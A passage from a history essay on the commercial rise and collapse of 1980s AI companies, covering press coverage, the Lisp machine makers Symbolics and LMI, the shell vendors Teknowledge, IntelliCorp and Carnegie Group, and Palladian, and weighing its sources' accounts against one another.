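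He may have dismissed the press too quickly, since articles had helped persuade those companies to set up AI groups. Phillips goes to the other extreme and writes that in some respects the press "created and then destroyed" the industry. Coverage in 1985 is a fair test of her view because it changed direction several times. In January, Financial World warned against a repeat of the hype of the 1950s. On 1 February, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that AI was out of favour with venture investors. By July, Business Week described a boom created by "eager investors", and in August the Chronicle listed AI among the areas most likely to grow fast.

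Gloomy articles in early 1986 did not stop Teknowledge from going public that year, and in March the Wall Street Journal reported that AI stocks were prospering, though some analysts advised caution. This suggests that bad press was not enough to destroy the industry. Reporters probably made the boom larger and the disappointment more public, but the companies' troubles with customers had other causes.

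### How the inference engine became "the AI"

After the bust, Schank returned to the subject in *Where's the AI?* (1991), which explains why so many companies had sold the same kind of product. He argues that the real skill in building an expert system lay in finding out what specialists knew and organising it. Business people who looked at a finished system asked where the AI was, and this answer would not have impressed a venture capitalist. They wanted something they could point to, so the developers gave them the inference engine.

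He thought this was misleading because the engine was fairly simple software. In the loan example, it would run just as well with foolish rules as with good ones.

Schank writes that the investors also wanted a product the company could sell 100,000 times, rather than a consulting business. A shell met both demands, since it contained an inference engine and any customer could buy it. Schank called the whole business "the great expert system shell game." A shell was useful only if ordinary programmers could learn in a few weeks what graduate students often failed to learn in years.

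He had learned from his own company, Cognitive Systems, how much work a shell leaves to the customer. The company spent about thirty person-years building ATRANS, a program that reads messages about international money transfers between banks, even though the subject was very narrow and it could draw on earlier research at Yale. Much of the work consisted of details such as bank name abbreviations, and he says his programmers, too, could fairly have asked where the AI was.

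Schank was not a neutral witness, since he had long criticised expert systems and in the same article promotes a rival method, case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by reusing the solutions to similar past cases. He also writes only that the exchange between developers and investors "probably" took place, and does not claim to have seen it.

Stanford researchers had built a separate inference engine, Emycin, before investors became involved. They had a good scientific reason, since they wanted to use MYCIN's reasoning program on other subjects. In 1985, INPUT gave a commercial reason for selling such tools, known as shells. Vendors found it hard to identify clear markets for finished applications, so a general tool looked like the safer investment. INPUT expected shells to be the fastest-growing part of the AI market, at 63% a year.

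## Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc.: the collapse of the special-purpose computer

Customers who bought a leading expert-system shell in the mid-1980s often needed a Lisp machine to run it. MIT researchers founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) to build these computers. By Phillips's figures, the companies raised more than $110 million between them, and both went bankrupt.

### What the hardware did for Lisp

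In the 1970s most AI laboratories ran Lisp on the PDP-10, a large Digital Equipment computer that many people used at once. Gabriel (2024), the founder of a Lisp software company, explains in the talk *AI* why they liked it. Lisp stores nearly everything as lists. Each link in a list holds two addresses, one for the item and one for the next link. A PDP-10 address took 18 bits and a word of memory had 36, so one link fitted exactly into one word.

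The same design limited the size of programs. With 18-bit addresses, the machine could address only 262,144 words, a little over one megabyte. A big expert system could need several times that. Longer addresses would have required two words per link and drastic changes to the Lisp software.

Lisp also does more checking than most languages. A variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer has to find out what it contains before using it. Withington (1991), in *The Lisp Machine*, gives the example of adding 2,147,483,647 to itself. A program in C, a conventional language, may answer −2, because the sum is too large for a 32-bit word and nothing checks for this. Lisp answers 4,294,967,294. To get there, an ordinary computer has to go through several steps:

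1. Find out what type of data the first value is.
2. Do the same for the second.
3. If both are small whole numbers, add them.
4. Check whether the sum fits into one word, and use a longer format if it doesn't.
5. Store the result along with its type.

On the first MIT Lisp machines, four bits of every 32-bit word were a tag that gave the type of the data in the other 28. The processor could check the tags while it did an addition, so the checking added almost no time.

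Lisp programs also create and discard lists constantly, and a routine called a garbage collector has to find the discarded ones and free their memory. The PDP-10 had no instructions to help with this, while Lisp machines did. Compiled programs were also smaller on Lisp machines. In an example from *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 study by Graylin, Kjolaas and other MIT students, a short factorial function took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the Lisp machine.

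Lisp machines lost most of these advantages when running programs not written in Lisp. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics for most of the 1980s, told Graylin and colleagues that a well-written database would run faster on an ordinary VAX.

### Two companies from one laboratory

Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and Jack Holloway began the Lisp machine project at MIT's AI Laboratory in 1974. By 1980 the laboratory had built about 30 machines, and Xerox, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were asking for some. Greenblatt wanted to start a company without outside investors and run it himself. According to Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Greenblatt's colleagues doubted that he could and thought that a computer manufacturer needed capital. Greenblatt later co-founded LMI. Knight, Holloway and Weinreb helped found Symbolics, which Noftsker, a former laboratory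 administrator, soon led.

LMI had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983, all built by hand. That year it took outside money after all, when Texas Instruments (TI) bought a quarter of the company. TI grew tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed its design and brought out its own Lisp machine, the Explorer. Phillips reports that TI won an order for 400 machines from another MIT laboratory at prices neither startup could match.

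In November 1985 LMI raised another $18.1 million, bringing its total to about $40 million. Its 1984 sales had been $10 million, and it had not made a profit since 1980. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Four weeks later, LMI's *Release 3.0 Software Upgrade Price List* (1987) still offered upgrades to existing customers, who had until the end of May to order. The American subsidiary of a Canadian company bought what was left of LMI, then failed because of an unrelated lawsuit. TI lost money as well. Tech Monitor reported that TI had set aside reserves in 1987 after a major manufacturing customer went bankrupt, and presumed that the customer was LMI.

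Symbolics took venture capital early, grew much faster than LMI, and went public in November 1984. Phillips gives it 58% of a $200 million market for Lisp machines in 1986, against 13% for LMI, 12% for TI and 9% for Xerox. Her source is a magazine article from 1 August 1986, so the figures either don't cover all of 1986 or are partly a forecast. A 58% share would be $116 million, close to Symbolics' revenue of $114.2 million, including services, in the fiscal year that ended that summer.

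Graylin and colleagues give these revenues, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Symbolics' product sales fell by 45% in two years. Its losses began in the summer of 1986, at the start of fiscal 1987, with a quarterly loss of $18.1 million after special charges. Tech Monitor reported early in 1987 that the company was laying off 160 people, 17% of its staff, and a year later that it had about 730 employees and was cutting another 10%.

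### How falling prices hurt Symbolics

Phillips writes that the price of a Symbolics machine dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. She may be comparing a standard early model with a small later one, since the company's 1988 prices ran from $36,000 to $125,000. Taken at face value, her figures mean that the price fell by about 19% a year:

($40,000 ÷ $140,000)^(1/6) ≈ 0.81

Symbolics would have had to sell about 714 machines a year at the old price, or 2,500 at the new one, to bring in $100 million. Its unit sales had to grow by 23% a year to keep revenue level. But in 1988 the industry analyst Harvey Newquist put the number of Lisp machines worldwide at about 7,000, so selling 2,500 a year would have meant adding more than a third of that number annually. Newquist also suggested that the machines might outnumber experienced Lisp programmers, which Weinreb calls hyperbole.

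Makers of general-purpose workstations such as Sun could charge low prices because they bought processors from Motorola or Intel, while Symbolics designed its own. If a processor cost $20 million to design, the design cost per machine would be $10,000 for 2,000 Lisp machines, compared with $100 for 200,000 ordinary computers. Withington, who worked at Symbolics, wrote in 1991 that the small market kept Lisp machines a few generations behind the best chip technology.

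Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became good at running Lisp. In 1986 Hewlett-Packard announced a Lisp system for its own computers, described in Cagan's *An Introduction to Hewlett-Packard's AI Workstation Technology* (1986). Gabriel's company, Lucid, supplied Lisp to most workstation makers. By 1988 a Sun workstation adequate for Lisp development cost as little as $14,000.

Users disagreed about how close workstations had come to Lisp machines. In a comment reproduced in lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007), the programmer Paul Graham says that Lucid's Lisp on a Sun was as fast as Lisp on a Symbolics machine. Withington said in 1991 that Lisp machines still equalled or beat the latest workstations. Weinreb described Lisp on workstations as "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes."

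Gains in a programmer's productivity could still justify the more expensive computer. Over three years, a $50,000 Lisp machine would cost $12,000 a year more than a $14,000 Sun, a tenth of what it cost to employ a knowledge engineer in the earlier example. If the Lisp machine made the engineer just over 10% more productive, it paid for itself. Noftsker's sales claim was that it made Lisp programmers ten times as productive as a VAX did, but serious users valued the machines too. The *Draft Lisp Environment Spec* from Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory calls the tools that came with them an indispensable part of the lab's work.

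The calculation changed once the program was finished. Giving 100 employees Lisp machines to run it would cost the customer $3.6 million more than giving them Suns, and most of the extra money would buy programming tools they would never use.

Weinreb says Symbolics knew it could really succeed only by selling machines to people who ran other companies' programs. It found only one company, the design-software maker ICAD, whose product ran exclusively on Symbolics machines. Other software companies had customers who needed to exchange data with programs that Symbolics machines could not run, or who wanted to use the same computer for other work.

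Xerox's experience suggests that a low price would not have been enough. In 1985 it introduced two Lisp machines at $9,995 and $15,865, roughly what a basic Sun cost three years later. Xerox still moved its AI business into a separate company, Envos, in 1988 and shut Envos down in 1989. TI gave up the Explorer early in 1991. Buyers wanted a cheap computer that also ran the growing range of software for Unix, the operating system most workstation makers shared.

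### Knight's and Weinreb's explanations

Knight told Phillips that Symbolics' management and marketing were never better than mediocre. He thought the company would probably have struggled even under better managers, because Sun was competing with it and government orders were falling.

Weinreb, who left Symbolics in 1988, lists the new workstations first among the causes of its decline. He says the company was slow to react because its staff believed their own "dogma" about special hardware and regarded anyone who questioned it as an outsider. He also blames quarrels among managers, costly property leases, cuts at DARPA and a backlash against expert systems around 1988.

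The two accounts agree on most points, but they are not independent. Both men were founders, and Weinreb wrote his comments partly in response to Phillips's thesis, which he praised. Engineers may also prefer the explanation that technology overtook a good product, so the evidence for each cause needs checking separately.

Plenty of evidence points to bad management at Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues found that everyone they interviewed had a different idea of the company's purpose. In 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development. It made its own monitors when it could not buy the kind its engineers wanted, and it wrote all its own software. David Moon, one of its leading engineers, said they "wasted a lot of time" on early versions of products that others later made better and more cheaply. One major new line of machines was about two years late.

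Managers saw the price problem. Electronics (1986) reported in April of that year that Symbolics was developing a one-board processor for a low-cost workstation, several months before the first losses. But they could not agree on a strategy. Brian Sear, hired in December 1986 to cut costs, wanted to compete more broadly with Sun and sell the software separately from the hardware. Noftsker wanted to concentrate on expensive machines for specialists. In January 1988 the board forced both out.

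The investors on the board also made mistakes, according to Graylin and colleagues. To save money, they delayed work on a cheaper chip and cancelled a project with Intel that would have let customers run finished Lisp programs on personal computers. Graylin and colleagues, who were students, had interviewed Noftsker, who considered the Intel project essential, so this may be largely his view. If it is right, the board's attempts to limit losses deprived the company of two ways to move beyond the expensive market.

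Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles in 1986, when sales were at their peak. It later needed less space and had trouble subletting the rest. The leases drained cash and probably shortened the company's life, but customers bought fewer machines for other reasons.

The effect of government spending is harder to judge. Graylin and colleagues link part of the fall in sales to the end of "Star Wars", the missile-defence program, whose contractors had bought many Symbolics machines. Weinreb doubts this and says the money came from DARPA's research grants. Either way, federal money had supported a large share of the market. But Symbolics was losing money by the summer of 1986, and Weinreb dates the DARPA cuts to the late 1980s, so those cuts probably deepened the decline rather than started it.

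Of these causes, only rival hardware clearly affected all four manufacturers. TI and Xerox were large companies with other businesses, and LMI had its own managers and investors, yet all three left the market within six years of its peak. Mismanagement and the leases explain only why Symbolics did not become a successful software company, even though customers admired its software.

Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 27 January 1993, according to court papers it submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Symbolics 1996), though Phillips gives the date as the 28th. In 1995 the company sold nearly all its assets for about $535,000. This left nothing for shareholders or for ordinary creditors, who had claimed $11.7 million. Symbolics had raised more than $70 million in venture funding, by Phillips's figures. Some of those investors may still have done well by selling their shares after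 the 1984 IPO.

### Did the press and investors blame AI?

The collapse of the Lisp machine business is weak evidence of whether AI methods worked, because an expert system written in Lisp applies the same rules on a Sun as on a Symbolics machine. Customers who switched to the cheaper Sun were still buying AI software, and had more money left to spend on it.

The manufacturers did lose some sales because of disappointment with AI. Phillips writes that excitement about AI had led many companies to buy Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them, and such companies were unlikely to buy more. But most of the fall in orders can be explained without assuming that expert systems had failed.

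Some of the trade press drew this distinction at the time. Tech Monitor blamed the 1987 layoffs on AI software companies rewriting their products in C to run on ordinary computers. Newquist wrote in 1988 that the cost of Lisp machines had made it inevitable that users would turn to Sun and its competitor Apollo for their AI work.

Other coverage mixed criticism of the computers with criticism of AI itself. *Re* (Horton, 1988), a message on the Usenet discussion network, reprinted much of an article from the May 1988 issue of The Institute, a newspaper for electrical engineers. The article attributed the drop in sales partly to cheaper workstations. It also quoted Thomas Martin, head of the AI program at Arthur D. Little, who said AI was "clearly not the broadly based technology people thought it was" a few years earlier. His firm had published the boldest of the 1986 market forecasts. Martin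 added that people had greatly underestimated the training needed to use the technology, a criticism of expert systems as well as of the computers.

In September 1988 the magazine Electronic Business published "Misadventures in AI: What Went Wrong at Symbolics". That December the Boston Globe ran "AI Alley's Longest Winter", using a nickname for the part of Cambridge where many AI companies had their offices. Someone who read only these headlines would have concluded that AI was in trouble, without learning that Sun was selling more computers to AI programmers.

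There is less evidence about investors. According to Withington, Wall Street had loved the Lisp machine companies because they were a "pure play" in AI, meaning that their fortunes were supposed to depend on a single market. For shareholders, this tied AI's reputation to the results of a computer manufacturer. Horton was replying to a reader who, in a discussion of Symbolics stock, recalled an article saying that many AI companies were losing money. The reader grouped Symbolics, LMI and Xerox with the software companies. One message can't show what professional investors thought, but it does show how easily people could overlook the difference between computer makers and software companies.

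Withington wrote that many customers had come to regard AI as "snake oil". He believed this hurt the Lisp language, and hurt Lisp machines even more because people saw no use for them beyond AI.

### Gensym, the software group that left

LMI also sold an expert system called PICON, which helped run industrial processes. In 1985 LMI announced process-control marketing agreements with Honeywell and another maker of control equipment. The PICON group left in the summer of 1986 and founded Gensym, which sold software and services for the same kind of work.

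According to Chemical Online, the oil company Amoco combined Gensym's diagnostic software with three neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, to estimate the composition of kerosene, diesel and other refinery products continuously. The instruments that measured composition sometimes broke down or drifted, and their results came more than half an hour late. The system reportedly saved Amoco more than $500,000 a year. Gensym had by then sold more than 5,000 licences in over 40 countries.

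Gensym went public in 1996, nine years after LMI's bankruptcy. In 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million, three and a half times LMI's sales in 1984. But its shares traded at about a quarter of their offering price, and its market value was only about $20 million. Chemical Online called Gensym's products tools for "intelligent systems". Gensym described them as "rule engine software" in its annual report for 2005.

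## Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Carnegie Group: selling tools that customers could not use

Customers who gave up Lisp machines for cheaper workstations still needed software for building expert systems. The best-known American suppliers were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Carnegie Group and Inference. The trade called them the "Gang of Four". All four lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988.

Phillips's thesis is the main source for the first three companies. In 2018 the Computer History Museum in California brought together several of their founders and employees. The transcripts, *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), add much detail, but the speakers were recalling events from thirty years earlier and sometimes contradict the records.

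| | Teknowledge | IntelliCorp | Carnegie Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1981 | 1980 | 1983 |
| Main shells | M.1 and S.1 | KEE | Knowledge Craft |
| Money raised by early 1986 | $17 million | $29 million | $11 million |
| IPO | March 1986 | December 1983 | 1995 |
| Sale or merger | Merged with American Cimflex around the end of 1988 | A $34 million sale fell through in 1991 | Sold to Logica in 1998 |

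### Teknowledge

Teknowledge had twenty founders and began by selling training and consulting. Denny Brown, who joined in January 1982, recalled courses that ranged from a one-day briefing for executives to a six-month programme for up to 24 students. Phillips writes that the company then decided it needed a product to succeed as a software firm. It released M.1, the $12,000 shell for personal computers, and S.1, a more expensive workstation shell that grew out of Emycin. The two were incompatible, so a customer whose project outgrew M.1 had to rewrite all its rules.

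The company hired several M.1 salespeople straight from business school. They had no time to prepare a proper demonstration, so they showed corporate buyers a program that chose a wine to go with a meal. The program did not impress the buyers, but M.1 began to sell because it was fairly cheap and ran on a PC.

Most of Teknowledge's early money came from large companies. General Motors raised its investment to $4.1 million, Procter & Gamble put in $4 million, the manufacturer FMC $3.2 million and the telephone company NYNEX $3 million. Such companies also ordered custom programs, and Brown said that this work became the biggest source of income. In the second half of 1985, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter.

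Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at $13 a share, which was 81 times its annual earnings of 16 cents a share. Suppose investors later decided that 15 times earnings was a fair price. Profits would have to grow more than fivefold just to keep the shares at $13:

81 ÷ 15 = 5.4

A consulting company's profits grow roughly in line with its staff. Teknowledge had about 200 employees at the end of 1987 and would have needed nearly 1,100 to reach the same goal through services alone. Selling software offered a faster way, so the company began work on Copernicus, a family of products for mainstream users in big companies.

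The software sold poorly. In mid-1987 Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge expected to lose about $2.9 million for the year on sales of about $20.5 million, partly because of weak software revenue. Two quarters later it lost $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million. According to Tech Monitor, it cut 60 jobs, closed its direct sales operation and said it would emphasise knowledge engineering services.

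By then Teknowledge had also damaged its service business. In 1987 it fired Barry Plotkin, who ran the custom applications group, and Brown says the group took a long time to recover. Brown is not a neutral witness, because he left to join Plotkin's next company, which Teknowledge sued.

Phillips puts Teknowledge's loss for 1988 at $10 million on revenue of $14 million, but the company still had $34 million in working capital and no debt when it announced the job cuts. American Cimflex, which sold computer systems for manufacturing, wanted a stock market listing when IPOs were difficult. Teknowledge had a listing and cash but, in Brown's account, did not know what to do with the money. The merged company kept losing money. It returned to the Teknowledge name in 1993 and was profitable by the end of 1994. Its main business became contract work for DARPA.

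### IntelliCorp

IntelliCorp started as IntelliGenetics, which sold software for analysing DNA. Feigenbaum and his three co-founders asked a venture investor for $1 million. The investor told them this was far too little, and they raised $2 million.

Its IPO in December 1983 was the first by an AI company, but Peter Friedland, another co-founder, said that the prospectus dealt almost entirely with biology, so the IPO is not strong evidence of investors' enthusiasm for AI. Two years later the company sold more shares, for over $22 million, with a prospectus almost exclusively about expert systems. In between, it had changed its name and launched KEE, and its revenue had risen from just over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985. In 1986 it sold 60% of the biology business to the oil company Amoco for $4 million.

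Friedland said that people bought IntelliCorp's KEE software "like chocolate candy bars" but that only very skilled people could use it well. IntelliCorp tried to teach these skills through apprenticeships, for which it could charge three times the industry's average price for training. Phillips found that IntelliCorp's engineers still built most of the successful applications or helped closely with them. Consulting and other services eventually brought in more money than the software.

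Some projects failed for reasons unrelated to KEE. The computer maker Sperry agreed to pay $4 million for consulting and the right to sell KEE, and used the shell to build SeatAdvisor, which was meant to get the airline Northwest Orient the highest possible price for each seat. Northwest merged with Republic Airlines during the work and dropped the project as a distraction.

IntelliCorp made its last profit in 1989, almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million. In 1990 it acquired another programming tool, KAPPA, and began to play down KEE. This confused its customers, who stopped buying. In August 1991 its chief executive, Tom Kehler, arranged to sell the company to the software firm KnowledgeWare for $34 million. The deal collapsed in November, when KnowledgeWare announced an unexpected loss, and Kehler left his post.

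By 1999 IntelliCorp was developing enterprise resource planning software, which companies use to manage their accounts, orders and stock. Feigenbaum and Friedland recalled that the company closed in about 2002, but Senator reports that it sold its assets in 2019.

### Carnegie Group

Carnegie Group's customers also financed it. Mark Fox, who founded it with John McDermott and two other Carnegie Mellon scientists, said the founders had no serious plans until Digital Equipment offered them contracts and equipment. Digital wouldn't sign without a business plan, so they wrote one to fit the offer. When Fox gave talks at other companies and mentioned Digital's investment, the companies first asked whether they could invest too.

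Ford invested $6.5 million in Carnegie Group, Texas Instruments $5 million and Boeing $1.6 million. The telephone company US West invested later. Carnegie Group took no venture capital. Many of these investors wanted to find out whether AI could help them, and they guaranteed the company millions of dollars of project work in addition to buying shares.

Carnegie Group developed general products, including the shell Knowledge Craft, but custom software made up 90% of its revenue in 1986 and 70% in 1990. Fox was the founding chief executive and later handed the job to an outsider. He recalled that he fired this successor for spending too much, took over again and made the company profitable within about nine months. Phillips cites a 1990 Harvard Business School case study that contradicts this, stating that Carnegie Group had never made a profit by 1989.

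The next chief executive, Dennis Yablonsky, came from sales and marketing. His article *The US West/Carnegie Group Strategic Alliance* (1990) presents the relationship as a fair exchange, in which a big telephone company got innovative software and a small firm got access to large corporate customers. By 1992 Carnegie Group had 175 employees and had been profitable for eight quarters.

In 1990 Carnegie Group tried to turn its separate customer projects into a shared product. Digital, Texas Instruments, Ford and US West joined it in developing a new system for storing and using corporate knowledge. Ford and US West planned to use the software, while Digital and Texas Instruments hoped to sell it. Tech Monitor reported that all four were testing the first version on their own applications. The system went on sale as ROCK, but Carnegie Group did not become a product company. In its annual report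 for 1996, it described its business as "client/server software development services".

Carnegie Group depended on a few large customers, so losing one could cause it serious trouble. In 1992 it lost its defence business, which had provided 40% of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. It recovered and raised $11.1 million in its 1995 IPO at $8 a share. The next year a telecommunications customer cancelled a contract worth 30% of revenue, and the shares later fell as low as $1.75.

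Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998 for $35 million, according to Logica's announcement. Fox remembered about $15 million, but the announcement is the better evidence. Carnegie Group then had about 300 employees and, by Fox's account, more than $30 million in revenue, so Logica paid little more than a year's sales. Fox blamed the low price on a lack of focus. The founders had worked on language, diagnosis, scheduling and military logistics, and buyers did not see a product company.

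### How selling shells led to consulting

The three companies had different investors and products, but all came to depend on services. For example, an insurer might want a program to assess claims. This example uses the earlier prices for KEE and a knowledge engineer.

1. The insurer buys KEE for $60,000. It gets tools for storing knowledge and reasoning with it, but no rules about insurance.
2. Its programmers don't know Lisp, and none of them has ever interviewed a specialist to work out rules. A short course doesn't make them knowledge engineers.
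3. The insurer hires two of the vendor's engineers for a year at $150,000 each. It now pays five times as much for help as it paid for the shell.
4. The engineers cost the vendor $240,000, which leaves $60,000 before other expenses. Fifty such customers would need 100 engineers, and there are too few to hire.
5. Shareholders want faster growth, so the vendor spends more on developing and marketing products.
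6. The next shell also arrives without rules, and its buyers need the same help.

The consulting could be very useful to customers. Teknowledge built a program for GMAC, General Motors' finance company, to examine car dealers' accounts for fraud or mismanagement. Only two people at GMAC knew how to do this, and they could not keep up. Shortly before the program was ready for testing, a dealer's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. The developers ran the unfinished program on the dealer's old accounts, and it detected the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. Brown, who told the story, added that building such systems had taken Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

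This success was recalled by someone from the company that built the system, and one case is weak evidence about the average project. It does show why better shells might not have solved the vendors' problem. Reid Smith of the oil-services company Schlumberger suggested at the same meeting that most of the effort went into gathering knowledge, and that the tools on sale helped little with that.

Phillips says that venture capitalists were behind the fifth step, but this is only partly true of these three companies. Carnegie Group had no venture investors, Teknowledge raised most of its early money from corporations, and IntelliCorp raised much more on the stock market than the $2 million it got in venture capital. At Teknowledge, the pressure for growth probably came more from a share price of 81 times earnings.

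Carnegie Group also shows that the need for consulting did not come from investors, since it depended on custom work even without a venture fund on its board. It stayed independent for about fifteen years, but it grew too slowly for its founders, who lost confidence in its managers and put it up for sale.

### Lisp, C and company databases

A finished expert system usually needed data that the customer already kept elsewhere. The insurer's program, for example, would have to look up each policyholder's past claims in a database on the company's mainframe. If the expert system was in Lisp, someone had to write a connecting program that did the following:

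1. Turn the expert system's question into a request the database could process.
2. Send the request to the mainframe and collect the records.
3. Convert the records into a form the Lisp program could use.
4. Return any decision to the company's main records.

Few people knew both Lisp and the customer's systems. Without a connection between the two, staff had to enter data twice and update both copies whenever something changed. Phillips says companies deployed very few of the expert systems they built, and she blames this problem in part.

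Computing departments also disliked supporting another language. The research group at the oil company Shell used IntelliCorp's software, and Feigenbaum tried to get it into the company's everyday operations. The manager of the computing department replied, "Are you kidding?" He had already struggled to get approval for another addition to the company's computer, and now he was being asked to add Lisp. Feigenbaum said vendors could sell to research groups but hit a "giant wall" at the departments that ran a company's main systems. Managers there feared for their jobs if anything went wrong.

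At the end of 1985, Teknowledge announced that it would stop supporting Lisp and work in C, which upset much of the AI community. IntelliCorp kept KEE in Lisp but ported it to more kinds of computer, and in 1987 announced a connection to mainstream databases. A PC version followed in 1988, but it needed ten megabytes of memory and 100 megabytes of disk space, far more than most PCs had at the time.

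Phillips concludes that companies that left Lisp early did better, and she names Teknowledge among those that delayed. But elsewhere in her thesis she describes Teknowledge as the first of the major expert system companies to switch. Teknowledge was losing money by 1987, while IntelliCorp was still selling a Lisp product when it made its 1989 profit. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and rewriting software is expensive. Still, their results suggest that Lisp made shells harder to sell but was not the main reason customers could not use them, since the insurer's specialists had to supply the rules whether the shell was written in Lisp or C.

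### Competition from $99 shells

Vendors also faced competition from much cheaper software. VP-Expert, a PC shell from Paperback Software, cost $99, so a customer could buy 121 copies for the price of one M.1. Paul Harmon, who wrote an industry newsletter, said that many jobs in staff training needed only 10 or 20 rules. Trainers could learn to write the rules themselves, and the shell supplied the rest of the program. Expert system specialists had thought it absurd that anyone would want such small tools.

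Customers bought the cheap shells for projects they could manage alone, which were also the ones most likely to produce software sales without consulting. The remaining projects were larger and needed knowledge engineers. Early in 1988, price competition forced Teknowledge to plan to sell Copernicus, which was still in testing, for 35% of the intended price.

Teknowledge sued Paperback Software, claiming that Paperback's products were too similar to its own. The spreadsheet company Lotus was also suing Paperback, which eventually shut down. By then other vendors had released workstation expert system software that competed with S.1.

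### Why relational databases did better

Relational databases make a good test of these explanations because their early history was so similar. A relational database stores information in tables, such as one for customers and another for their orders, and lets users combine them. The historian Thomas Haigh compares the technology with expert systems in Communications of the ACM. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, developed relational databases from an idea that many people doubted, and startups with university connections sold them as a general tool. Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful companies. Haigh argues that the expert system market could not last because most customers struggled to develop the skills they needed and found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones.

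In 2018, Haigh suggested to the founders that they had expected to sell an engine with many uses, like a database, but had mostly become service companies that understood particular fields. Several of them blamed management. Feigenbaum said that AI was too little known in the early 1980s to attract the best executives. IntelliCorp had five chief executives. Haigh did not think management explained what happened across the whole industry. He said that someone in the database business was going to become a billionaire, even if it wasn't Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle.

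Friedland made a stronger objection to blaming the need for consulting. Software from successful companies such as Oracle and SAP was also extremely difficult to install. By his estimate, a bank that spent $1 billion on SAP's software would spend another $3–4 billion getting it to work. He was giving round numbers from memory, but if he was broadly right, customers will pay for a great deal of help when they badly need the product. Some of that money went to consulting firms such as KPMG, so SAP did not have to employ everyone who installed its software. Shell vendors in the 1980s had few independent experts to whom they could have left this work.

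The most important difference was probably in what customers already had. The bank in the earlier loan example would have records of its own customers' incomes and payments, and a database gave it a better way to use them. An expert system needed the loan officer's reasons for approving or refusing an application, which nobody had written down, and the bank could get no benefit from the shell until someone did.

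The database was also easier to keep current, because the bank records each customer's payment as part of its normal work. To update a lending rule, a specialist has to notice that it is wrong and a knowledge engineer has to correct it. Feigenbaum said that Digital spent $2.7 million a year, in 1987 dollars, on this kind of upkeep for XCON.

Brian McCune, who co-founded another AI company, pointed out that databases replaced systems that every large company already used. A database salesperson could offer to do an existing job better, and the customer had a budget for it. Companies had no existing software for capturing expertise, and many of the first buyers were only experimenting. Harmon argued that expert systems never had a large market. Friedland and Doug Lenat, a co-founder of Teknowledge, disagreed. Lenat thought the demand existed but the tools were too hard to use. He recalled that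 customers of Inference's shell usually began by turning off its advanced features.

Databases also had a common language, SQL, which IBM had developed and Oracle and its main competitors adopted. A programmer who learned it for one company's database could use much of that knowledge with another's. The expert system companies had no equivalent, and even Teknowledge's two shells could not share rules. Brown saw this as a serious disadvantage. McCune and Herb Schorr, a former IBM executive, thought instead that industries usually agree on standards after their products have succeeded. The lack of a standard may therefore have been as much a result of the weak market as a cause of it.

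The inference engine was easy to copy. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees attended an all-day tutorial on expert systems in the mid-1980s and had decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the same thing into their own database. They told him, "We don't need you guys." Senator confirms that rule processing later became a feature of Oracle and other databases. Customers could then apply rules to data they already had, without buying a separate shell or connecting it to their database.

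## Palladian, Gold Hill and Lucid: how the venture money stopped

The shell vendors could fall back on consulting when their software did not sell. Palladian, Gold Hill and Lucid relied more on venture capital, and each new round depended on whether investors still expected a large sale or an IPO. Palladian spent all its investors' money and closed. Gold Hill's investors forced it to lay off half of its remaining staff, and Lucid's investors refused to put in more money. Most of the detail on all three companies comes from Phillips.

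### Palladian

Philip Cooper had sold one software company when he enrolled at MIT's business school to look for a business in AI. In 1984 he used his master's thesis as the business plan for Palladian. The company raised more than $20 million in venture funding from investors including Kleiner Perkins, Venrock, Morgan Stanley and Harvard University.

Cooper programmed the expertise of MIT professors into Financial Advisor. This avoided the main weakness of shells, but Phillips suggests that Palladian may have stumbled because it used academic rather than industry knowledge. The name also made the program sound as if it were only for finance directors, and in December 1986 the company renamed it Management Advisor. A few months later Palladian moved it from Symbolics machines to cheaper Apollo workstations. According to Tech Monitor, Palladian believed it was the first to offer a general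 business expert system on such a computer.

Palladian's revenue probably never exceeded $3 million a year, or about 32 copies at $95,000 each. To triple their $20 million, the investors would have needed a buyer to pay at least $60 million, even if they owned the whole company. That was 20 times its best year's revenue, whereas Logica later paid little more than one year's revenue for Carnegie Group.

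In 1987 Palladian released the Operations Advisor, a program for planning manufacturing, at $136,000 a copy. It sold poorly, and before the end of the year Carnegie Group bought the whole product for $30,000. The company couldn't make the existing software work, so it rewrote the program for the PC and by 1990 was selling it for $4,000 a copy.

Palladian needed high prices to justify what its investors had spent. Carnegie Group could recover its purchase price by selling eight copies, though it also had to pay for the PC version. The 97% price cut therefore does not mean that the program had lost 97% of its value.

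Cooper resigned in August 1987. By then estimates of Palladian's annual revenue had fallen to $1–2 million, and its three best programmers had left. A new chief executive from IBM took over, but the company laid off its remaining staff and closed in May 1989. In a later conversation with Phillips, Cooper blamed the price and the company's failure to move away from Lisp and Symbolics machines in time. He said competition had not been a problem.

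### Gold Hill

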